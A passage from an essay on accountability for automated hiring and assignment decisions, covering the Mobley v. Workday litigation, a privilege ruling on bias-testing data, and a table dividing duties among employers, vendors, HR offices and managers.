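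A ruling about evidence may matter as much for accountability as the agent theory. Law360 reported that the court held on 1 June that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company doesn't have to hand it over. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs can't check that claim against the test data, although they may be able to run their own analysis of application records. In Bovens's terms, the forum can impose consequences but can't question the actor on a central point.

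Regulators have done less than private plaintiffs. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting Mobley, but according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI.

The agent theory could plausibly extend from hiring to assignment, because employers can delegate the choice of who gets a shift or a transfer in much the same way. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court made discriminatory transfers easier to challenge by holding that an employee must show some harm, but that the harm need not be significant. However, no court in Mobley's case has considered assignments. An employee may also find it harder than an applicant to show that the vendor changed the outcome, since a manager who knows her has usually approved the plan. Mobley's case would not help the major,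 because American courts have generally held that the main federal law against job discrimination does not cover uniformed personnel.

### Dividing the duties

An employer can largely settle who answers for an assignment before anything goes wrong by writing down what each person has to do and who may question them about it.

| Role | Duty | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a performance report | Describe what the person did, accurately and specifically | The author's superior |
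| Data owner | Show people their files before each run and correct errors by a deadline | The HR office |
| Rule-setter | Record a reason for each rule, weight and cut-off, and look at who falls just below it | The head of the organisation, and a union or works council if there is one |
| Vendor or in-house developer | Compare results across groups, disclose known weaknesses and updates, and allow outside tests | The employer under its contract, and the courts where the law allows |
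| HR office | Give reviewers enough time and information, and measure whether they catch errors | The head of the organisation and an independent auditor |
| Approving manager | Use the time available, record a reason, and report when the time is too short | Her superior, or somebody else if the superior set the limit |
| The employer as a whole | Explain the result to the assigned person and correct it if it is wrong | The assigned person, with a court, tribunal or inspector behind them |

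B should not have to work out which of these people made the mistake. The employer should first give B an explanation and a remedy, then settle responsibility internally. The data owner would have to explain the quarterly updates, and the HR office would have to explain why the manager's screen showed no certificates. If the vendor had designed that screen and refused to change it, the employer could try to recover its costs under the contract.

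As some managers will object, this could let individuals avoid responsibility if the employer paid B and did not investigate further. Each duty therefore needs a named person responsible for it. The employer should tell B which office was at fault and what it has changed, but it doesn't need to tell B which clerk entered the date.

Even if duties were divided well and everyone performed theirs, the major would have little recourse. Suppose the report was accurate, the developers compared the branches and found no significant gap, and the reviewer sampled files from below the cut-off, but the major's was not among them. Nobody deserves blame for the exclusion. The service can still explain it and offer a place on the next course, but by then another officer may have the command that the major wanted. The major may also never learn that there was anything to ask about, in which case nobody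 has to explain the exclusion.

Staff turnover creates another gap in accountability, especially in armed forces, where people change posts every few years. By the time somebody discovers the fault, the official who chose the cut-off may be in another country or retired, and the reviewer may have a different job. The service can attach each duty to the office, so that its current holder has to explain the old decision from the records. But it would be unfair to punish the new holder for a predecessor's choice, and it may no longer be possible to penalize the predecessor.
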